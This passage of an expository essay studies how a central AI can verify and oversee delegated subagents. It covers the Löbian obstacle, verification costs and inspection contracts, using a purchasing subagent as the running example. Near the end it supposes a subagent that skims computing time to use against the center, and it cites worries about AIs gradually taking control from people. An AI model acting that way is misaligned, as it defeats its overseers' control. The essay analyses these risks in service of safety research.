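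Jensen and Meckling would count the cost of such checks as monitoring only if the checks were meant to limit the agent's straying. Here the center is watching the payment provider, not the subagent, and would have the same reason to do so if it bought the filters itself. One monitor can also serve every subagent that uses the provider. Most of this part of the cost therefore comes from acting in an uncertain world, and a merged AI would bear it with or without delegation.

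The method works only for assumptions whose failure the monitor can detect, such as a limit on charges, and not for the assumption that two competing sellers have different owners. If a faulty device overwrites the kernel's memory, it may overwrite the monitor too. Because detection is also delayed, the subagent has to keep a reserve for whatever it may be charged before the next check, as with the rented computers that take time to shut down. Both the size of that reserve and the claim that canceling a card stops further charges depend on further assumptions.

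Stopping also has to be safe. Canceling an order for filters may only postpone an experiment, but canceling a weekly delivery of liquid nitrogen could ruin every frozen sample in the laboratory. Perseverance could not stop halfway down. Its descent took about seven minutes and its signals took about eleven to reach Earth, so the descent ended before the controllers learned that it had begun.

### A subagent that cannot call home

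The usual plan is to stop and ask the center what to do. This works only if the subagent can wait safely for the answer. Suppose a purchasing subagent supplies air filters to a remote station that has enough stock for 30 days. It can stop buying for two weeks while a radio link is down. At a station near the closest star beyond the Sun, a question and its answer would take about eight and a half years, so the station would need that many years' stock.

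Designers can give a distant subagent several modes instead. In its normal mode, it might compare sellers, negotiate and order in advance, with a proof that depends on 20 assumptions. If one of those assumptions fails, the subagent could switch to a simpler mode that orders a fixed quantity from a known supplier, with a proof that depends on only five. In a last mode, it might repair old filters, with a proof that depends on two. Each step trades some value for a guarantee that is harder to break, like moving down the table of card limits.

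The subagent may eventually face a situation that breaks the assumptions of every mode. For example, the supplier has vanished, the filters are beyond repair, and a stranger offers a replacement of unknown design. A verified rule could make the subagent refuse, but refusing would leave the station without air. If the rule lets it choose, no proof covers the choice, and the outcome depends on the subagent's aims and judgment. The center won't learn what the subagent did until more than four years later.

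## Whether a proof can cover a subagent that reasons and delegates in turn

A subagent near another star would also need helpers, such as a program to negotiate with a new supplier. It could not wait eight years for the center to approve a helper's code, so it would have to decide for itself which programs to run. It might use the center's method and run a program only after proving that doing so is good. The center could not list the subagent's actions in advance, so it would have to decide whether to approve the subagent based only on how it chooses them.

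In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn. They found that a standard theorem of logic blocks the most natural design, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

### The step the center cannot prove

Let T be the theory, meaning the axioms and rules of logic, in which the center writes its proofs. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, would do. Suppose the subagent also uses T, and takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is good. The center would like to argue as follows:

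1. The subagent's code shows that if it takes an action, T proves that the action is good.
2. If T proves that an action is good, then the action is good.
3. Every action the subagent takes is therefore good.

Step 1 is ordinary program verification. Step 2 is harder, even though the center already relies on T for everything else, because the center has to prove it in T for every action the subagent might consider, including bad ones.

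Suppose the budget is 1,000, the ledger stands at 640, and the subagent is considering an order for 400. The statement 640 + 400 ≤ 1,000 is false, so step 2 holds for this order only if T never proves the statement. T can refute it, and a theory that both proves and refutes a statement proves every statement, so to establish step 2 for even this one order, T would have to prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this kind can do that.

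### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published a more general result in 1955. With □φ standing for "T proves φ", Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves.

The proof uses three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves x, then T proves □x, because T can check the proof.
- (b) T proves that if □(x → y) and □x, then □y.
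- (c) T proves □x → □□x.

It also uses a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ. Gödel's methods make it possible to write such self-referring sentences. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. By (a), T proves that line 1 is provable. Using (b) twice, T then proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. By (c), T proves □L → □□L. Together with line 2, this gives □L → □φ.
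4. The supposition turns this into □L → φ.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and by (a) it proves □L.
6. From □L and line 4, T proves φ.

If T could establish step 2 of the center's argument for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is good, including the order for 400.

### Why the center should not simply assume it

The center could add step 2 as an axiom that covers proofs in the enlarged theory itself, but Gödel's result makes any such theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, illustrate the problem with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes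 that the button gets pressed either way, so it can wait. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

A purchasing subagent whose goal is for filters to arrive eventually could put off the order forever in this way. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

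### A series of weaker theories

The simplest repair gives each subagent a slightly weaker theory than the program that built it. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". None of these theories vouches for itself. A chain of three delegations would look like this:

| Program | Theory | Strongest theory whose proofs it can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Center | T₃ | T₂ |
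| Station manager | T₂ | T₁ |
| Negotiator | T₁ | T₀ |
| Courier booker | T₀ | None |

The center proves that the station manager acts only on proofs in T₂, and uses the axioms of T₃ to conclude that those actions are good. The manager approves the negotiator in the same way, and the negotiator approves the booker. The booker can still book couriers, but it cannot use this argument to approve another subagent that acts on proofs.

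Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself only seven times, a limit they find unsatisfactory. Starting with an infinite index does not help, because each delegation must use a smaller index than the last, and any decreasing sequence of these indices is finite.

The limit still allows a great deal of ordinary delegation. It restricts the depth of the chain, not the number of subagents, so a center with T₃ can give T₂ to a thousand station managers. If each program builds ten others, the twentieth generation has 10²⁰ members. The center could also start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which is hardly longer to write down. An AI that used up one level in each nightly update would then last about 2,700 years, but one that rewrote itself every second would run out of levels in 12 days. Later programs can prove less. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, for example,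 and T₀ does not, though this loss is unlikely to matter for booking couriers.

### Constructions without a fixed limit

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer two ways to avoid running out. One uses an endless series of theories in which each relies on the next. In the obvious version, raising every index by one turns a proof in the first theory into a proof in the second. The first theory can prove this, so it ends up relying on itself and becomes inconsistent. The repair is to let the nth theory rely on the next only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as standard set theory. The first theory can check this condition for any particular n but cannot prove it for every n, which blocks the index-raising argument. However, the first theory also proves that some n violates the condition, and therefore that standard set theory is inconsistent, which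 makes it a poor basis for an AI's plans.

Their other construction adds a whole number k whose value the theory leaves open. If k is above zero, whatever the theory proves is true with k − 1 in place of k. For example, if the subagent proves that the budget is safe for k steps, the center can conclude that it is safe for k − 1. Reasoning outside the theory, one can show that k may be as large as one likes. But it is hard to say what k would represent to an agent using the theory.

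Fallenstein and Soares describe a better result, found by Fallenstein, for a restricted class of properties. There is an endless series of theories that prove only true statements, each of which can rely on the next for claims of the form "at every step, this condition holds", provided that a program can test the condition at each step. Their example is "Up to this step, the AI has not destroyed the world", which assumes that a program can simulate the environment. "Up to this step, spending is within budget" has the same form, so a chain of subagents could pass on the budget limit indefinitely. "The filters eventually arrive" does not have this form, because no finite number of steps without filters refutes it. Adding a deadline, as in "The filters arrive within 30 days", gives it this form and also prevents endless procrastination.

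Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented some of this theory in working software, as a version of "if provable, then true" for higher-order logic (HOL), which several proof checkers use. They built a model of HOL inside HOL and showed that certain kinds of statement are true in the outer system if the inner one proves them (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). The basic version needs an assumption about very large infinite sets that works only once, much like a single step down the series of theories. Fallenstein and Kumar extended it with model polymorphism, a technique that allows repeated use. They intend it for a system that can replace every part of itself, including the part that makes replacements, and still satisfy a safety property.

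### One checker for every generation

The center can also do without step 2. It can prove that every descendant has to send its orders through one fixed checker, which releases an order only if it comes with a proof in T that the order fits the budget. The checker also starts all new programs and gives them no other route to the outside world, so the rule holds however long the chain becomes. The center can prove this in T because the claim is about which proofs the checker accepts, not whether their conclusions are true. The designers supply step 2 by trusting T themselves, as they already did when they accepted the center's own proofs, so nobody has to trust a descendant's reasoning.

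In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for a similar approach to programs that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification must carry a proof, designers can prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing.

A shared checker also keeps the risk of an unsound checker from growing with the length of the chain. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that the checker or its theory is unsound, that risk is the same for one generation or a thousand. If each of a thousand generations designed its own checker, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that all were sound would be only 37 percent.

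The designers have to word the rule carefully. Suppose they define an action as acceptable if it is good or if T proves it acceptable. Then T proves "if T proves that the action is acceptable, then it is acceptable", and by Löb's theorem T proves every action acceptable, however bad. The budget rule avoids this problem because it requires a proof about money rather than acceptability.

A descendant can replace the checker with a faster or stricter one by proving in T that the new checker accepts a statement only if the old one would have. That proof does not require step 2, and it would permit repairs like those Lean's developers made to their kernel in 2026, if the descendant found the bug before anyone exploited it. But a descendant could not use this argument to adopt a stronger theory, so the whole chain is limited to what T can prove.

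A fixed checker also does not help a center that must prove each change to be an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares found that carrying on might lead to a later version with an inconsistent theory, which can "prove" that any policy is best, including the one that really is. Since the machine cannot rule out that a later version would adopt the best policy this way, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

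### Agents that reason by probability

People rely on mathematics without proving that their own reasoning is sound, and an AI might do the same by assigning probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this to look for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would trust its later self, meaning that it would not prefer to modify that later self if given the chance.

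Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, which Dai introduced in 2009. An agent that follows it takes whichever action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. If only its outward behavior affects the result, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, since it could have put the same behavior in the plan. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen all its actions has no later decisions to trust.

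Their most informative theorem covers the version that decides one situation at a time. It has five assumptions:

- A modification changes only one other decision, and cannot force further modifications.
- Forcing a decision through a modification is worth exactly as much as making that decision without one.
- The agent values its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best combination of choices.
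- The agent is certain that its best later choice, considered alone, also belongs to the best combination.
- The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule.

An example adapted from theirs shows why the fourth assumption is needed. Two stations run copies of one purchasing subagent, and each copy must choose between an old filter standard and a new one. The laboratory gains 10 if both choose the new standard, 5 if both choose the old one, and nothing if they differ. If a copy assigns probability p to the other choosing the old standard, it expects a gain of 5p from choosing the old and 10(1 − p) from choosing the new, so it chooses the old whenever p is above 2/3. Both copies may therefore choose the old standard and gain only 5, and an agent that foresaw this would want to modify them.

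Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and describe the restrictions on modification as severe. They compare the third assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They hope to replace it with a realistic account of agents that have not finished thinking, based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. In 2025 this was still a conjecture. Using probabilities does not automatically avoid the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, designed partly to get around the obstacle, suffers from the paradox in almost the same form.

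Even a complete theorem of this kind would guarantee less than a proof about the budget. It would show that the center, given its beliefs, would not want to change the subagent. If the center wrongly believes that a seller is honest, it will not want to correct a subagent that makes the same mistake. The theorems also describe one agent at different times, with the same utility function and starting beliefs, so they fit copies of the center better than they fit specialists.

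### When the obstacle matters

The subagent can avoid this obstacle for the budget limit by adding up the prices instead of looking for a proof. The center can then verify the test with Hoare's rules, as it did for the purchasing loop, without having to claim that T's proofs are true. The same approach works for any property that a program can test one action at a time.

Omohundro's answer to undecidability is to design systems to be verifiable, which also works for a laboratory with three or four levels of delegation. It works less well for a program that will build a better program, and so on for a million generations. The center cannot analyze the loops of the millionth program, which may use principles nobody has discovered yet. It can only argue that each generation will approve the next for good reasons, and Löb's theorem restricts that kind of argument.

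The obstacle therefore matters most for an AI that keeps redesigning itself, aims to improve its own logic, and pursues a goal that no checker can test action by action. Such an AI would probably have problems with its specification before it reached this obstacle. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, call proofs about AI premature because it is still unclear what to specify, but they think formal methods can already help explain how a system reasons about itself.

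## Whether proof costs less than the problem it solves

Even when the center can state a property and prove it, the proof may cost more than it saves. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, a proof is monitoring if the center pays for it and bonding if the subagent's supplier pays. Someone has to write the specification, find the proof and repair it whenever the program changes. In return, the center may save on rents, other monitoring and residual loss.

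Let S be the cost of the specification, P the cost of the first proof, n the number of later changes and R the average cost of repairing the proof after each. If B is everything the proof saves over the program's life, the proof pays when

S + P + nR < B.

Suppose S is 20, P is 100, and the purchasing subagent's code changes four times a year, with each change requiring a proof repair that costs 15. Over ten years the proof costs 20 + 100 + 40 × 15 = 720. In the hidden-action model, a proof of care saved at most 6 per purchase, so the laboratory would need at least 12 purchases a year to break even. With the smaller saving of 3, it would need 24. If the program changed every night, repairs alone would cost 54,750, and the laboratory would need about 915 purchases a year even at a saving of 6.

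### What seL4 cost

The verification burden of a program is the labor, money or tokens needed to prove it correct, divided by the amount needed to write it. The seL4 kernel is a good test case because its developers recorded their labor in detail.

They spent 2.2 person-years on the code, including a prototype in another language, and about 20 person-years on the proof. About 9 of those 20 went into general tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 into seL4 itself. The developers expected that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6. Several different ratios follow:

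| Proof effort | Programming effort | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 person-years | 2.2, the actual effort | 9.1 |
| The 11 specific to seL4 | 2.2, the actual effort | 5.0 |
| All 20 person-years | 4, an estimate for conventional development | 5.0 |
| The 6 forecast for a new kernel | 2.2, the actual effort | 2.7 |

A commonly quoted burden of 5 comes from the third row, which divides by the effort a standard formula predicted for the kernel rather than the actual effort. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years, but that figure includes design and documentation as well as code and proof.

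Counting lines gives a higher ratio. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the main proofs at about 165,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 19 to 1. For CertiKOS, another verified kernel, *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) gives 13 to 1. Some evidence from seL4 and other large projects also suggests that proof length grows with the square of statement length. If so, a statement half as long needs a proof a quarter as long, which favors proving a few short properties over specifying everything a program does.

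Verification can be worth a high cost. Student projects and work on a second processor had exposed 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification then found another 144. The developers also compared their costs with those of a strict security certification, which would have cost $87 million by an industry rule of thumb and provided less assurance. Even at $500,000 each, twenty person-years would cost $10 million.

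### Repairing a proof after a change

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes an old objection that a modified program may be no easier to verify than the original. For seL4 it was easier, but the cost depended on what changed:

- Small optimizations needed repairs roughly in proportion to their size.
- A system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and program, and less than a week of proof work.
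- A large set of features, including interrupts and separate address spaces, took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify again.
- A new way of replying to messages affected less than 5 percent of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort.

The last change took a lot of work because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. The number of altered lines is therefore a poor guide to R. Changing how the purchasing subagent sorts offers would leave the budget proof unchanged. Allowing refunds would alter only a few lines, but the total spent could then fall, and every proof that assumed it could only rise would have to be revisited.

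A proof can also break when a change to the program leaves its behavior the same. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) made such changes to verified Lean programs and found that some proofs no longer worked, though changing a single name repaired many of them. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* lists proof reuse across changing designs as an open problem. It suggests proving an abstract version of the program correct, then separately proving that the real code matches it, so that a new implementation requires redoing only the second proof.

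### How AI has changed the price

Bursuc and colleagues measured how often language models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, a task they call vericoding. In 2025, models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Models had to write more of the proof themselves in Lean, because Dafny and Verus fill in many proof steps automatically. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), six newer models together solved 62 percent of 423 specifications from three of the vericoding benchmark's sources. They did much worse on arithmetic with very large numbers, where two Claude models each solved 7 of 62.

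Results improve sharply when the program already exists and the prover can make many attempts. On the VERINA benchmark, Ye and colleagues found that the best model proved 4.9 percent of the theorems in one attempt. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a correct program and specification for each VERINA task and can spend up to $30 on each proof. It proved all 189, at an average of 42 cents each with the cheapest model. The system uses ordinary automation for routine steps and the language model only for steps that need an idea, such as a loop invariant.

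*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested general coding agents on 100 theorems from real software projects. Without special tools, Claude Code and Codex proved 93 to 100 of them. The method mattered as much as the model. With the same model, one agent proved 96 theorems for $157 and another proved 86 for $2,011.

| Task | Proved | Cost of AI |
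|---|---|---|
| Short programs (Yao and colleagues) | 189 of 189 | $80 |
| Proof goals generated from existing programs (Yao and colleagues) | 285 of 300 | $116 for those proved |
| Theorems from software projects (Lwin) | 93 to 100 of 100 | $68 to $157 |

Whole repositories are harder to verify. In Yao and colleagues' test on 43 tasks with many connected theorems, ordinary coding agents completed at most three, and the new system completed 26. *LARK* (2026), which verifies AI-written programs for graphics processors, allowed $50 to $200 for each verification. On its simpler tasks, the proofs used 95 to 99 percent of the tokens.

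AI agents have also helped verify an entire operating system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof for xv6, a teaching system of 6,657 lines. The agents ran for 2,153 hours on subscriptions that cost less than $3,000, plus the cost of rented computers. Two researchers guided them with 6,058 prompts over 102 days, so the researchers' time probably cost much more than the AI. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

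*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimated that it would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million for AI to prove seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals, at $12.60 each. At the 41 cents per goal that Yao and colleagues paid (second row of the table), the total would be $29,000 to $57,000. But neither total includes the work of figuring out what the goals are. seL4 needed more than 150 invariants, and establishing them took 80 percent of the effort in the first of its two main proofs.

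Human experts still do some of that work. A presentation published by Lean (2026) describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. The developers of F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, report a similar division of labor. Experts wrote the specifications, and AI agents then made a change spanning 253 commits and hundreds of files. The developers still had to audit what the specifications omitted, such as the speed of the resulting code. They also recommend checking that a definition means what its author intended by proving small examples, such as that reversing the list 1, 2, 3 gives 3, 2, 1.

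### What mathematics shows about software

The most dramatic results come from mathematics, such as the computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem by teams of AI agents. Lwin's system also proved all 672 problems in a collection from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, at an average cost of $4.72 each. These results show that AI can find and connect very long chains of reasoning at low cost, and that large teams of agents can share the work. Both abilities should help with verifying software.

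Mathematical proofs are much weaker evidence about the rest of the cost of verifying a program. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. It will never change, so nobody has to prove it again after an update. Yao and colleagues point out that a mathematical problem usually relies on definitions from a shared library, whereas each program introduces its own. Before an agent can prove anything about the purchasing subagent, someone has to define an order, a payment and a refund, and decide how they relate.

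As proofs take less effort, specification makes up a larger share of the total. seL4's abstract specification took about 4 person-months, one sixtieth of the effort that went into the proof. If AI cut the proof effort by a factor of a hundred and did nothing for the specification, the proof would take 2.4 person-months, less than the specification. AI can help write specifications too, but the models tested so far often left out part of what the program had to do.

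A faithful specification can be very valuable even for code that seems to work, because testing misses some residual loss. Ma and colleagues found that about a quarter of an AI's software repairs that passed every test were still faulty.

### How much there is to save

If agency costs are small, a proof may not be worth producing even if it takes little work. Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists' models usually predict modest rents, although these models assume perfectly rational agents. He knows of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He thinks it plausible that rents and other agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work.

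The cost of a proof does not depend on how often the program runs, which partly favors proof. Suppose poor delegation loses 3 percent of the value of every purchase, and a proof that costs 720 would prevent that loss. The proof saves more than it costs once purchases total more than 24,000, whether one subagent makes them or a thousand copies do.

Hanson was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that people would gradually lose control to AI systems. Christiano replied that this could happen without unusually high rents, because AIs could collect ordinary rents, become a powerful group and later come into conflict with people. The equivalent inside a merged AI would be a subagent that keeps 6 units of computing time from each purchase. After 10,000 purchases, it would have 60,000 units to use against the center. This danger would not appear in a model of a single purchase,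 which would include only one modest rent.

The economist Daniel Garrett adds that the literature does not rule out harmful incentives when the principal has overlooked something the agent could do, such as lowering carbon dioxide by a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Economists have had little reason to model such cases because the conclusion is obvious.

Another objection is that economists have rarely studied principals who reason less well than their agents. This matters for people who employ superhuman AI, but less for a merged AI, whose center will usually be more capable than its specialists. Hanson's evidence therefore fits ordinary shirking inside a merged AI fairly well, but it does not show how much to spend on preventing rare disasters. A proof that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a million saves 1,000 a year on average, which is more than its ten-year cost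 of 720.

### Inspecting some of the work

The savings from a proof also depend on what the center would do without one. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study a principal who can pay for a second opinion. In their example, a client buys code from an AI service without knowing which model wrote it. Compiling the code is a nearly free first check, and the client can then pay an expert to examine some modules. The client announces in advance which results will lead to an inspection and what it will pay in each case.

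Finding the best such contract is NP-hard in general. It becomes tractable if the agent has only a few possible actions, because with n actions the principal needs to inspect after at most n − 1 of the possible first results. It is also tractable if costlier actions make better results more likely and the second opinion is an independent draw from the same distribution as the first.

The purchasing subagent can either take care or not, so the center needs to inspect after only one result. Suppose the center inspects only if the filters last, and an inspection costs 5 and reveals whether the subagent took care. As before, care costs 3 and raises the chance of lasting filters from 0.6 to 0.9. If the center always inspects lasting filters and pays only when it finds that the subagent took care, it pays the subagent 3 on average and spends 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on inspections. The total is 7.5, already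 less than the 9 it would pay without inspections.

Random inspection is cheaper still. The center can inspect a fraction p of the lasting filters and pay 3/(0.9p) whenever it finds that the subagent took care. The subagent still expects 3, but inspections cost 4.5p. At p = 0.1 the total is 3.45 and each payment is about 33. At p = 0.01 the total is 3.045 and each payment is about 333. The center can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more each time, so there is no best contract. Garbuz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the principal would want to use costly inspections. The game has no Stackelberg equilibrium, which would be a best choice for a party that commits first and knows how the other will respond.

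In this limit the center's cost approaches 3, the same amount it would pay with a proof of care. But the subagent would have to accept a tiny chance of an enormous payment, and the center would have to be able to make that payment. Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract exists again under either of two realistic restrictions. In the first, the principal cannot commit to an inspection rate, so it must be equally willing to inspect or not when the time comes. In the second, an inspection can never increase the agent's pay.

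Under the second restriction, suppose the center pays only for lasting filters and withholds payment if an inspection reveals carelessness. It does best to inspect half of the lasting filters and pay 5 for each filter that qualifies. A careful subagent then expects 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5, and a careless one expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.5, so the subagent is willing to take care. Payments average 4.5 and inspections cost 2.25 on average, for a total of 6.75. Compared with this contract, a proof of care saves 3.75 per purchase instead of 6.

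Random inspection sometimes helps less. In an example with three actions, Garbuz and colleagues found that it lowered the cost from 6.6 to 6.375 if inspections could not raise pay, and to 6.315 if the principal could not commit to an inspection rate. Inspections also come after the purchase and, like a bonus, would not prevent a misplaced decimal point.

### What to prove about the purchasing subagent

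The best candidate for proof is the budget ledger and the code that issues payments. The property to prove is short, the code rarely changes, and a mistake could empty the account. A real project suggests how much work such a proof might take. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes a proof, for a model of a blockchain, that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. The proof took 4 person-weeks by hand in 2025, and the company thinks AI agents could now reduce that to less than one.

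Suppose specifying the ledger costs 5, proving it costs 20, and each yearly repair costs 5. The total over ten years is 75. If the proof removes a 1 percent chance each year of losing 10,000, it saves 1,000 on average in that time. The center should also prove that the subagent has no other way to pay, since the ledger's guarantee depends on it.

The code that ranks offers is a closer decision. Suppose its specification costs 15, its first proof costs 60, and a proof would prevent losses of 50 a year. The code changes every week, and repairing the proof after each change costs 5. Over ten years, verification would cost 2,675 and prevent losses of 500, so the center should rely on tests. If AI lowers the cost of each repair to 0.5, the total falls to 335 and verification is worthwhile. For code that changes this often, cheaper repairs matter far more than a cheaper first proof.

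It would also take little work to prove that the subagent opens every test report before it orders. The center should prove only that the cutoff limits the influence of the network that scores sellers' descriptions. Nobody can yet specify what it means to weigh a report well or to know what the laboratory will need next year. The center would do better to check those judgments by reviewing a random sample of orders.
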